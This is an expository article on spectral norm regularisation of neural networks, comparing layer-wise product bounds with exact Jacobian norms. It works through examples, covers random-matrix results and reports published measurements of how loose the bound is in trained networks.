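# Upper bounds versus exact computation of the spectral norm in neural network regularisation

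## The Jacobian, its spectral norm and the two kinds of penalty

Spectral norm regularisation is a family of methods for training neural networks whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. A network without that property can misclassify a picture after a change too faint for a person to notice, and many researchers also connect high sensitivity with poor performance on new data. The methods add a term to the training objective that grows with the network's sensitivity, and they differ mainly in what they measure. Some measure each layer separately, and the product of these measurements is an upper bound on the sensitivity of the whole network. Others measure the whole network at the training points, which takes more computation.

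In *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*, Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022) argue that the upper bound is not the quantity of interest, so lowering it may restrain a network more than necessary. In *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) object that penalties applied at data points leave the function unregulated away from the data.

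### The Jacobian and its norms

Take a network that computes a function $f$ from $n$ input numbers to $m$ output numbers. Its Jacobian at an input $x$ is the $m \times n$ matrix $J(x)$ whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial f_i / \partial x_j$, the rate at which output $i$ changes as input $j$ changes. For a typical classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that means 1,000 rows (one per class) and 150,528 columns (one per colour value per pixel). If $\delta$ is a small change to the input, then

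$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\delta .$$

The spectral norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch any vector:

$$\|J\|_2 = \max_{\|v\|=1} \|Jv\| = \sigma_1(J).$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. A matrix maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid (possibly flattened), and the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the half-lengths of its axes. So an adversary who can move the input by a distance $\varepsilon$ can move the output by about $\varepsilon \|J(x)\|_2$ by choosing the direction that $J(x)$ stretches most. A step of the same length in a random direction usually moves the output far less. Whether the shift changes the predicted class also depends on how far ahead the winning class was.

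The Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. It is therefore at least as large as the spectral norm and at most $\sqrt{r}$ times as large, where $r$ is the number of non-zero singular values. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 3 has spectral norm 4 and Frobenius norm 5. For a ten-class classifier, the factor is at most $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2, however many pixels the input has.

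### Linear regions and the product bound

Most of the networks in this literature use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the rest alone. With weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$ and bias vectors $b_1, \dots, b_L$, a two-layer network computes

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = W_2 Z_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 ,$$

where $Z_1$ is a diagonal matrix with a one for each unit whose input is positive and a zero for each of the others. $Z_1$ depends on $x$, but only through the pattern of active units. Inside a region of input space where that pattern stays the same, $Z_1$ is constant and the network is a linear function plus a constant. The same substitution at every layer of a deeper network gives the identity from which Johansson and colleagues start:

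$$J(x) = W_L Z_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots Z_1 W_1 .$$

Crossing into a neighbouring region flips at least one diagonal entry, which can change the Jacobian abruptly. The derivative may not exist on the boundaries between regions, but these have zero volume.

The product bound follows in two lines:

$$\|J(x)\|_2 \le \|W_L\|_2\,\|Z_{L-1}\|_2\,\|W_{L-1}\|_2 \cdots \|Z_1\|_2\,\|W_1\|_2$$

$$\le \|W_L\|_2\,\|W_{L-1}\|_2 \cdots \|W_1\|_2 .$$

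The first line holds because a product $AB$ stretches a vector by a factor of at most $\|B\|_2$ and then by at most $\|A\|_2$. The second holds because a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones cannot lengthen a vector. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, credit the first bound of this kind to early work on adversarial examples by Szegedy and colleagues. The last line does not depend on $x$, so the bound holds at every input. The drawback is looseness, the ratio of the bound to the quantity it bounds, which arises chiefly because neighbouring layers rarely stretch along matching directions and because inactive units remove part of the signal.

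The derivation works for any 1-Lipschitz activation, not only ReLU. The output of such an activation never changes by more than its input does, so the diagonals contain derivatives of size at most one instead of zeros and ones. Some popular activations slightly exceed this limit. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, put the maximum slope of GELU at about 1.13 and that of Swish at about 1.1, so each such layer contributes a factor slightly above one. They also correct earlier papers that gave the sigmoid's maximum slope as 1 instead of 1/4. A residual block, which adds its input $x$ to the output of some layers $\phi(x)$, contributes a factor of at most one plus the bound for $\phi$. Standard dot-product self-attention, the core of the transformer, has no finite bound of this kind over all inputs, because its sensitivity grows with the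 size of the input.

### The Lipschitz constant

The Jacobian describes one input. The Lipschitz constant describes a whole region, as the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two of its points:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \neq y} \frac{\|f(x) - f(y)\|}{\|x - y\|} = \sup_x \|J(x)\|_2 .$$

The second equality, which Scaman and Virmaux take from a theorem of Rademacher, ties the two ideas together: over all of input space, the Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm that occurs anywhere. People speak of the global constant when the region is the whole input space and of a local one when it is a neighbourhood of some input. For training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it follows that

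$$\max_i \|J(x_i)\|_2 \;\le\; \mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\le\; \prod_{l=1}^{L} \|W_l\|_2 .$$

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, use these lower and upper bounds to study trained networks. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant itself is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P equals NP. The difficulty lies in the search over inputs, since computing the Jacobian norm at a single input is an ordinary linear algebra problem.

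### Power iteration on a single matrix

The textbook way to find singular values is a full singular value decomposition, which factors the matrix completely and takes time proportional to $m^3$ for an $m \times m$ matrix. A training loop that needs the largest singular value at every update cannot usually afford that. Power iteration is the standard substitute. It starts from a random vector $v$ and repeats two multiplications,

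$$u \leftarrow W v, \qquad v \leftarrow W^{\top} u ,$$

rescaling $v$ to length one each time so that the numbers stay in range. The estimate of the spectral norm is $\|Wv\| / \|v\|$.

This works because the starting vector is a mixture of the input directions that belong to the singular values, and each round multiplies the component along direction $i$ by $\sigma_i^2$. The component that belongs to $\sigma_1$ grows fastest and eventually dominates, provided that the random start contains some of it, which it does with probability one. For the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 3, starting from equal parts of both directions, the estimate is 3.54 before any round and 3.78, 3.92 and 3.97 after the first three rounds.

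All four estimates lie below the true value of 4 because $\|Wv\|/\|v\|$ cannot exceed the spectral norm for any $v$. The error shrinks at least as fast as $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^T$ over $T$ rounds, a rate that Luo and colleagues quote from the standard reference on matrix computation. When the two largest singular values are nearly equal, the method needs many rounds to settle on a direction, but even a wrong mixture of the two corresponding directions gives a decent estimate of the norm.

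The procedure needs only the results of multiplying by $W$ and by $W^{\top}$, so the matrix does not have to be stored in memory. It therefore extends from one layer to the Jacobian of a whole network.

### The two training objectives

Write $\ell(f(x_i), y_i)$ for the ordinary loss on training point $x_i$ with label $y_i$. The layer penalty, which Yoshida and Miyato proposed in 2017, leads to the objective

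$$\min_{W} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \|W_l\|_2^2 .$$

The Jacobian penalty, in the general form that Johansson and colleagues give, leads to

$$\min_{W} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} h\big(\|J(x_i)\|\big) .$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $h$ is usually either the identity or the square. Johansson and colleagues use the spectral norm with the identity. Others use the squared Frobenius norm, which is convenient because random projections of the outputs give an unbiased estimate of it without iteration. Johansson and colleagues restate the layer penalty without the factor of one half, so a value of $\lambda$ in their paper corresponds to twice that value in the 2017 formula.

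The layer penalty contains no $x_i$, so its computation per update does not depend on the batch size, whereas the Jacobian penalty needs a separate norm for every point in the batch. The layer penalty also acts on the function everywhere, including where there are no data.

There is also a mismatch between the layer penalty and the bound that motivates it, which Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, point out: the penalty adds layer norms while the bound multiplies them. The sum does control the product, since the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

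$$\prod_{l=1}^{L} \|W_l\|_2^2 \;\le\; \Big( \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \|W_l\|_2^2 \Big)^{L} .$$

But the two penalties rank networks differently. In a two-layer ReLU network whose layers both have norm 1, multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 4 and dividing the second layer's weights by 4 leaves the function, its Jacobian and the product bound unchanged. The sum of the squared layer norms, however, rises from 2 to just over 16. Unlike the Jacobian penalty, the layer penalty therefore depends on which weights represent the function.

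The gradient of $\|W\|_2$ with respect to $W$ is $u_1 v_1^{\top}$, the outer product of the left and right singular vectors for $\sigma_1$. A gradient step on the layer penalty alone therefore shrinks the largest singular value of each matrix and leaves the others unchanged. Weight decay, which penalises the squared Frobenius norm of the weights, shrinks all the singular values by the same factor.

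### Three distinctions

An upper bound guarantees that the true value is no higher. A power iteration estimate carries no such guarantee and can underestimate the spectral norm, which is the unsafe direction. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) warn about this in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* and offer an alternative that converges to the spectral norm from above. The literature is careless about the distinction; even the survey by Luo and colleagues describes power iteration as giving an upper-bound estimate. The product of the exact layer norms is an upper bound on the network's sensitivity. If power iteration supplies those norms and stops early, the computed product can in principle fall below the true Lipschitz constant, though in a deep network the exact product is usually far enough above that constant to prevent this.

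**One input or all inputs.** The Jacobian norm at a training point, its average over the training set, its maximum over that set and the global Lipschitz constant are four different numbers, and an author may call any of them the network's sensitivity. Khromov and Singh note that the average can be far below the maximum, so a small average does not establish a small Lipschitz constant. The relevant number depends on the purpose. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) favours measurements on the data, arguing that a network only receives inputs from a small part of its input space. A guarantee against an adversary must cover at least a whole neighbourhood of the input. The choice also affects how to interpret the looseness of a bound. The ratio of the product bound to the Jacobian norm at one point reflects both the gap between the bound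 and the global constant and the gap between the norm at that point and its largest value over all inputs.

**Soft penalty or hard limit.** A penalty trades sensitivity against the loss, and the norm depends on where the two balance, so no value of $\lambda$ guarantees a particular norm. A hard limit fixes the norm in advance. Gouk and colleagues impose one by projecting each weight matrix back within a set limit during training. Miyato and colleagues divide each matrix by its own spectral norm, which they call spectral normalisation, so that each layer's norm and the product bound are both 1. They stress that the 2017 penalty is not designed to set the norm to a chosen value. In practice, how closely a hard limit holds depends on the accuracy of the estimated norm. For example, dividing the diagonal matrix above by 3.78, the estimate after one round, leaves a spectral norm of about 1.06.

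### What "exact" means

Johansson and colleagues use "exact" in their title to mean that they estimate the norm of the Jacobian itself rather than a bound on it. The word does not indicate how accurate the computed value is. They explain in a footnote that they run only one round of power iteration per estimate because they found that accurate enough, so "near-exact" is a better term for the estimate.

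Recent work on image generation uses the same method with more rounds. *MIMFlow* (2026) multiplies a vector $v$ alternately by the Jacobian $J$ and its transpose until it converges, then uses $\|Jv\|$ as the estimate of the spectral norm. *Conditioning Matters* (2026) attributes this choice of method to the size of the Jacobian, which in image editing with diffusion models has tens of thousands of rows and columns, too many to store, let alone decompose. Automatic differentiation, which computes gradients in training, supplies each matrix-vector product without forming the matrix.

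Researchers compute full decompositions mostly when the matrix is small or has special structure. A classifier with ten outputs has a Jacobian with ten rows, which can be computed in ten backward passes. For convolutional layers that wrap around at the image's edges, a Fourier transform splits the layer's matrix into many small blocks. Decomposing every block gives the exact norm, but Delattre and colleagues describe this method as very slow. They also use "exact" loosely, applying it to a power iteration estimate for convolutions.

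For a given input, the true Jacobian norm lies between a near-exact estimate and the product bound. If the iteration stopped too soon, dividing the bound by the estimate overstates how loose the bound is at that input, unless the layer norms in the bound are also underestimates.

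## A small network worked by hand: where the product bound goes wrong

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units, two outputs, no biases, and the weight matrices

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices are diagonal, so the network consists of two separate paths. Path 1 runs from $x_1$ through hidden unit 1 to output 1, and path 2 runs from $x_2$ through hidden unit 2 to output 2:

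$$f(x) = \big(3\max(x_1, 0),\; 2\max(x_2, 0)\big).$$

When both inputs are positive, both hidden units are active and the Jacobian is $W_2 W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(3, 2)$, with spectral norm 3. The layer norms are 3 and 2, so the product bound is 6 and the looseness is 2. The bound multiplies the largest stretch in $W_1$, which lies on path 1, by the largest stretch in $W_2$, which lies on path 2, even though no signal travels along both paths.

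If $x_1$ becomes negative, hidden unit 1 switches off, the Jacobian becomes $\mathrm{diag}(0, 2)$ and its norm falls to 2. The bound stays at 6, so the looseness at this input is a factor of 3. The bound is twice the network's global Lipschitz constant of 3, which is in turn 1.5 times the norm at this input.

### Where each penalty pushes

The first matrix has diagonal entries $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = 1$, and the second has $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 2$. With both units active, the Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(a_1 b_1, a_2 b_2)$. Training lowers a penalty by moving each weight against the penalty's derivative with respect to that weight. The derivatives for the off-diagonal entries are all zero, and those for the diagonal entries are as follows.

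| Weight | Value | Half the sum of squared layer norms | Product bound | Jacobian norm, both units active | Jacobian norm, only unit 2 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $b_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| $b_2$ | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

With both units active, $a_1$ is the only weight whose reduction lowers both the layer penalty and the Jacobian norm. The layer penalty also reduces $b_2$, the larger entry of $W_2$. Cutting $b_2$ from 2 to 1 halves the product bound to 3, but the Jacobian is then $\mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$ and its norm is still 3. The cut halves the response of output 2 to $x_2$, even though path 1 determines the norm. The norm is most sensitive to $b_1$, because $a_1$ multiplies any change in $b_1$ by 3. The layer penalty does not act on $b_1$, since it is the smaller entry of $W_2$. Penalising the product bound instead of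 the sum of squares changes the sizes of the derivatives but not which weights have nonzero derivatives.

Comparing the penalties at the same final sensitivity is fairer. Suppose only the penalty acts on the weights, in small steps, until the norm with both units active has fallen from 3 to 2. The Jacobian penalty ends with $a_1 \approx 2.91$ and $b_1 \approx 0.69$, and the Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(2, 2)$. The layer penalty ends with $a_1 = 2$ and $b_2 \approx 1.33$, and the Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1.33)$. Both networks have norm 2, but the layer penalty has also reduced path 2 by a third, which does not lower the norm.

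Weight decay would have produced the same Jacobian as the layer penalty, $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1.33)$. In *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, Yoshida and Miyato (2017) expect the layer penalty to preserve more information about the input than weight decay does, because it acts only on the leading singular value of each matrix. Here, though, each path runs through exactly one leading entry, so the layer penalty shrinks both paths by the same factor and is not selective across the network as a whole.

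The last column of the table shows how the Jacobian penalty depends on the data. Where only unit 2 is active, the norm is $a_2 b_2$ and the penalty acts on path 2. If both units are active at half of the training points and only unit 2 is active at the other half, the average derivatives are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 0.5, and all four weights shrink.

### The sum of squares and the product

Rescaling whole layers changes the layer penalty but not the function or the product bound. Doubling $W_1$ and halving $W_2$ keeps the bound at 6 but raises the sum of the squared layer norms from $9 + 4 = 13$ to $36 + 1 = 37$. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the smallest possible sum with a product of 6 is 12, when both layers have norm $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$.

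A network that minimises the loss plus the layer penalty must have equal layer norms, since otherwise rescaling would lower the penalty without changing the loss. The sum of squared norms is then $L P^{2/L}$, where $P$ is the product bound, so at such a minimum the layer penalty is in effect a penalty on the product bound. *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Models* (2022) and *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (2021) use the same argument for weight decay but apply it to one neuron at a time. The weight decay penalty is smallest when each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms.

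Rescaling single neurons can change the product bound without changing the function. Doubling $a_2$ and halving $b_2$ gives $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(3, 2)$ and makes $W_2$ the identity. The product bound is now 3, which is exactly the Lipschitz constant, so the earlier bound was loose by a factor of 2 because of the weights, not the function. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes this kind of rescaling as a step after training that turns a network into a functionally identical one with some desired property.

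Training can also find the tight version, so the layer penalty's flaw is less serious than it appears from the gradient table. The layer penalty pushes $b_2$ down. If the data require output 2 to keep its slope, the loss pushes $a_2$ up to compensate, which does not increase the layer penalty as long as $a_2$ stays below $a_1$. The network can keep the Jacobian $\mathrm{diag}(3, 2)$ while the sum of squares falls from 13 to 10, and then to 6 once the two layers have equal norms. Part of the penalty's effect is therefore to rearrange the weights rather than flatten the function.

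In a network without activations, rearranging the weights can make the product bound exact if the hidden layers are wide enough. Any matrix with singular value decomposition $U \Sigma V^{\top}$ is the product of $U\Sigma^{1/2}$ and $\Sigma^{1/2}V^{\top}$, whose norms multiply to the norm of the original matrix, and a similar factorisation works with $L$ factors. With ReLU between the layers, mixing hidden units generally changes the function, so training has much less freedom to tighten the bound this way.

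Both penalties depend on the scale of the network's outputs. Multiplying the last layer of a classifier by ten, biases included, never changes the predicted class, but it raises the Jacobian norm and the product bound tenfold. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* gives this as a reason not to rely on a Lipschitz bound alone when predicting how well a network generalises.

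### Directions that do not line up

The worked example is an extreme case of misalignment: the direction that $W_1$ stretches most comes out perpendicular to the one that $W_2$ stretches most. In general, let $u$ be the first left singular vector of $W_1$ (the direction in which its most stretched input emerges) and $v$ the first right singular vector of $W_2$ (the input direction that $W_2$ stretches most). If each matrix has one large singular value and the rest are negligible, then

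$$\|W_2 W_1\|_2 \approx \|W_2\|_2\,\|W_1\|_2\,|\langle v, u \rangle| .$$

The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. At 60 degrees the bound is twice the true norm, and near 90 degrees the second layer discards nearly everything the first layer amplified. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) works through the same situation to explain why a potent direction in one layer does not by itself make a network vulnerable. Its bound multiplies the layer norms by alignment terms of at most 1.

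Scaman and Virmaux state that the product bound for a ReLU network equals the Lipschitz constant only when the activations map the first singular vector of each layer to the first singular vector of the next. An activation layer can only multiply each coordinate by a number between 0 and 1, which limits how closely it can align one vector with another. To measure this limit, they take random unit vectors $u$ and $v$ and choose the active units that maximise the inner product after activation. In a wide layer, about half of the products $u_i v_i$ are positive and half are negative, so without activations they nearly cancel. Switching off the units with negative products leaves a sum that tends to $1/\pi$, about 0.32, as the layer widens.

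When one singular value dominates each layer and the singular vectors are random, the product bound is loose by a factor of at least $\pi$ for every activation layer. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers between them, so the factor is at least $\pi^4 \approx 97$. Scaman and Virmaux tested this prediction on synthetic networks with 100 units per layer, random orthogonal singular vectors, a first singular value of 1 and all others equal to $r$. The product bound for these networks is 1 at every depth. When $r$ was small, their refined bound, SeqLip, which treats neighbouring layers in pairs, fell with depth as the theory predicts.

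The other singular values set a limit to this gain. Let $r_k$ be the ratio of the second singular value to the first in layer $k$, and $m_k$ the largest inner product that an activation pattern can achieve between layers $k$ and $k+1$. Scaman and Virmaux prove that the refined bound is at most the product bound times

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \sqrt{(1 - r_k - r_{k+1})\, m_k^2 + r_k + r_{k+1} + r_k r_{k+1}} .$$

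In the worked example $m_1 = 0$, $r_1 = 1/3$ and $r_2 = 1/2$, so the expression under the root is $1/3 + 1/2 + 1/6 = 1$ and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. The refined bound is nevertheless exact, at 3. The theorem is informative mainly when the second singular values are small. When all the singular values of a layer are equal, the layer stretches every direction alike, so misalignment has no effect.

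### Activations

An inactive unit usually lowers the Jacobian norm, as in the worked example, but it can also raise it. Consider two functions of a single number,

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad h(x) = |x+1| - |x-1| .$$

The networks $g$ and $h$ have the same weights, a column $(1, 1)$ followed by a row $(1, -1)$. Each layer has norm $\sqrt{2}$, so the product bound is 2. For $x > 1$, both units of $g$ are active, their slopes cancel and the Jacobian is zero. Between $-1$ and 1, only one unit is active and the slope is 1, the largest that $g$ reaches. The activation in $h$ is the absolute value, so its slope between $-1$ and 1 is 2 and the bound is tight.

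The product bound has to hold for every 1-Lipschitz activation, including the absolute value. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the bound's conservatism to this generality. The slopes of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh lie between 0 and 1, but the bound does not use the fact that they are never negative.

### Residual branches

The Jacobian of a residual block is $I + A$, where $A$ is the Jacobian of the residual branch, and the bound on its spectral norm is $1 + \|A\|_2$. If $A = -0.5\,I$, the block halves its input and has norm 0.5, but the bound is 1.5. If $A = +0.5\,I$, the bound is also 1.5, and it is exact. The bound uses only the norm of $A$, which does not show whether the branch reinforces the input or cancels it.

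Here a layer penalty can increase the norm it is meant to reduce. Suppose the branch is a single linear layer with weight matrix $A = -0.5\,I$. The penalty shrinks $A$ towards zero, which lowers the bound from 1.5 towards 1 but raises the true norm from 0.5 towards 1. No choice of $\lambda$ corrects this, because the two gradients point in opposite directions.

Luo and colleagues extend the rule to any network whose connections contain no loops. They multiply the Lipschitz constants along each path from input to output and add the results. A chain of ten residual blocks has 1,024 such paths. For a plain chain, the sum over paths equals the block-by-block product, although Luo and colleagues describe the product as significantly tighter. If every branch in the ten-block chain has Lipschitz constant $a$, both are $(1 + a)^{10}$.

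### Inputs far from the data

Suppose that every training input in the worked example has $x_1 < 0$ and $x_2 > 0$. The Jacobian norm is then 2 at every training input, and the steeper slope of 3 occurs only in a half-plane that contains no data. The loss does not depend on $a_1$, so the layer penalty can shrink $a_1$ without harming training accuracy. The Jacobian penalty has zero derivative with respect to $a_1$, so it leaves the steep region unchanged.

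*Stable Rank Normalization* gives two reasons why the bound is a bad estimate: its independence from the data, and misalignment. But if a later input has $x_1 > 0$, the network does have a slope of 3 there, and Miyato and colleagues had this case in mind when they objected to penalties at data points. The looseness that comes from ignoring the data is therefore a fault only if the network will never receive such inputs. Misalignment accounts for the gap between 3 and 6 in the worked example, and this gap is a fault whatever inputs the network receives, because no input has a Jacobian norm above 3.

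### How looseness grows with depth

The looseness of the product bound multiplies across layers. Stacking five copies of the worked example gives ten weight matrices. With positive inputs every unit is active, so the Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(3^5, 2^5)$ with norm 243, while the product bound is $6^5 = 7{,}776$. The bound is too large by a factor of 32, or about 1.41 per layer. At 1.5 per layer, the factor would be about 58 over ten layers and about 3,300 over twenty. Residual chains can be far worse. Ten blocks with $A = -0.5\,I$ have a true norm of about 0.001 and a bound of about 58.

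For random matrices, the true norm is known exactly and the misalignment arises without being designed. Let each $W_l$ be a large $N \times N$ matrix of independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance $1/N$. Its spectral norm is close to 2. The underlying theorem, which Zhou and Schoellig (2019) quote in *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures*, is that an $N \times n$ matrix of independent standard normal entries has expected norm at most $\sqrt{N} + \sqrt{n}$. The product bound for $L$ layers is therefore about $2^L$.

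For the product matrix itself, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, give

$$\|W_L \cdots W_1\|_2^2 \;\to\; \frac{(L+1)^{L+1}}{L^L} \approx eL ,$$

where the limit is that of large width and the approximation holds for many layers. The formula predates its use in deep learning. *Generating random density matrices* (2010) has it as the upper edge of the Fuss–Catalan distribution, which describes the squared singular values of such products. Pennington and colleagues write that the largest singular value grows linearly with depth, but by their own formula it is the square that does so. The norm grows only like $\sqrt{eL}$.

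| Layers | True norm | Product bound | Looseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.86 | 32 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 5.34 | 1,024 | 192 |
| 20 | 7.46 | 1,048,576 | about 140,000 |

The reason is again misalignment. A random matrix of this kind leaves the length of a typical vector almost unchanged and stretches only a few rare directions by a factor of nearly 2. The next matrix is drawn independently, so its rare directions are different, and in high dimensions they are almost certainly nearly perpendicular to those of the first. *Products of Independent Gaussian Random Matrices* (2015) shows that the $L$-th root of the true norm tends to 1 as $L$ grows. The bound includes a factor of 2 for every layer, so the looseness per layer tends to 2.

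Activations widen the gap between the product bound and the true norm. In a wide random ReLU network, about half of the units are inactive at any input, so the weights must have variance $2/N$ for the signal to keep its size. Each layer then has norm $2\sqrt{2}$, and the bound over ten layers is 32,768. The true Jacobian norm is about 7.4, according to the formulas of Pennington and colleagues. With random orthogonal weights, scaled by $\sqrt{2}$ for the same reason, the bound is 32 and the true norm is about 5.1. An orthogonal matrix stretches all directions equally, so this factor of about 6 comes from the inactive units alone. Without activations, unscaled orthogonal layers give a Jacobian whose singular values are all 1, and the bound is exact.

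Zhou and Schoellig compared the product bound with the norm of the multiplied-out weight matrices in sampled networks of various widths and depths. Both grew with depth because they drew the weights with variance 1, but they estimate that the ratio between the two roughly doubles with each added layer whatever the variance. They present the norm of the multiplied-out matrices as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for all 1-Lipschitz activations, which is not true in general. For example, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but its weight matrices multiply to 2.

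Training makes the layers depend on one another, so the random case describes a network only at the start of training. Finding out how loose the product bound is after training requires measurement.

### When the bound is tight, and when looseness does no harm

The product bound equals the Jacobian norm at an input if the direction each layer stretches most is mapped to the direction the next layer stretches most, and every unit that carries this direction is active. This holds for a single linear layer, for the rescaled version of the worked example, where both units are active, and for a stack of orthogonal layers without activations. Luo and colleagues survey ways to keep weight matrices orthogonal during training. Designers of certified classifiers use these methods to keep the bound tight.

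A loose bound can still be a good penalty. Let $B$ be the bound, $K$ the Jacobian norm and $c = B/K$ the looseness. If $c$ were the same for every network that training might reach, penalising $B$ with weight $\lambda / c$ would be identical to penalising $K$ with weight $\lambda$. The usual search for the best weight would then find the right value without anyone knowing $c$, so even a looseness of 192 would not matter. The exponent in the layer penalty also reduces the effect of looseness, because over ten balanced layers the penalty depends on $B^{1/5}$, and $192^{1/5}$ is only about 2.9.

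This weakens the complaint by Johansson and colleagues that the bound may restrain a network more than necessary, at least if it concerns only the amount of restraint. The trouble starts when $c$ depends on the weights. Taking logarithms separates the two effects:

$$\nabla \log B = \nabla \log K + \nabla \log c .$$

Penalising the bound in effect penalises both the norm and the bound's looseness, and the looseness term can cancel part of the norm term. In the worked example, $\log K$ has derivative 1 with respect to $b_1$ and $\log c$ has derivative $-1$, so the bound's derivative with respect to $b_1$ is zero. $\log c$ also has derivative 0.5 with respect to $b_2$, a weight on which $K$ does not depend. The gradients of the layer penalty and the Jacobian norm are about 75 degrees apart, and changing $\lambda$ rescales the penalty gradient without changing this angle.

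When the bound has to serve as a guarantee, its value matters as well as its gradient. A bound 192 times too large guarantees stability only for input changes 192 times smaller than the network can withstand, and there is no $\lambda$ to adjust to compensate.

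## How loose the product bound is in trained networks

Khromov and Singh measured how far the product bound lies above the Jacobian norms of trained networks. They used ordinary networks, without any penalty on sensitivity, and computed two numbers for each: the product bound, and the largest Jacobian norm over the training set or a sample of it. The ratio of these numbers, here called the measured gap, has two factors:

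$$\frac{\prod_l \|W_l\|_2}{\max_i \|J(x_i)\|_2} \;=\; \frac{\prod_l \|W_l\|_2}{\mathrm{Lip}(f)} \;\times\; \frac{\mathrm{Lip}(f)}{\max_i \|J(x_i)\|_2} .$$

The first factor is how far the bound exceeds the global Lipschitz constant. The second is how far the largest norm found over the data falls below that constant, which can happen because the function may be steeper at an untested input.

### A network with two inputs

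When a network has only two inputs, searching a dense grid can separate the looseness of the product bound from the error of measuring the Jacobian norm only at training points. Khromov and Singh drew 45 points from three overlapping clusters and trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units until it classified all of them correctly. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 over a grid of a million points. A grid over a square with sides twice as long gave the same maximum. The product bound was 389.1, which is 2.86 times the largest norm at a training point. That ratio is the product of a factor of 2.70 from the looseness of the bound (389.1/144.2) and a factor of 1.06 from searching only the training points (144.2/135.8).

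The training points worked well because the function changes fastest near the boundaries between classes, and the clusters overlap, so some training points lie close to a boundary. Well-separated clusters would have been a harder test. Khromov and Singh argue that natural images also lie near boundaries, since otherwise tiny adversarial changes could not alter the predicted class.

An input grid is impossible for images, because even two values for each of the 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet classifier would make $2^{150{,}528}$ points. Semidefinite programming and exact search can give tighter global values, but only for small networks.

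### Training time

The next networks classify MNIST1D, a dataset of 4,000 training examples with 40 input numbers each and ten classes. In a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, the largest Jacobian norm grew 63-fold during training and the product bound 66-fold, so the measured gap ended almost where it started. From epoch 2,500 to epoch 83,000, the bound grew roughly as the 0.59th power of the number of epochs and the norm as the 0.46th power, which widened the gap by a factor of about 1.6. The gap must therefore have shrunk by about a third in the first 2,500 epochs.

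Khromov and Singh fitted such powers to the late phase of training in four settings. The last column below shows the difference between the two exponents, which is how fast the measured gap grows.

| Network and data | Product bound | Largest Jacobian norm | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, MNIST1D, cross-entropy loss | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| One hidden layer, MNIST1D, squared-error loss | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
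| Five-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| ResNet-50, sample of ImageNet | 7.32 | 0.49 | 6.83 |

The gap widened slowly in the two small fully connected networks and narrowed slightly in the convolutional one. It widened much faster in ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 weight layers. Between epochs 60 and 90, its fitted curves show a 20-fold rise in the bound and a 1.2-fold rise in the Jacobian norm. Judging by the bound alone, a reader would conclude that the network became drastically more sensitive in the last third of training.

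### Width

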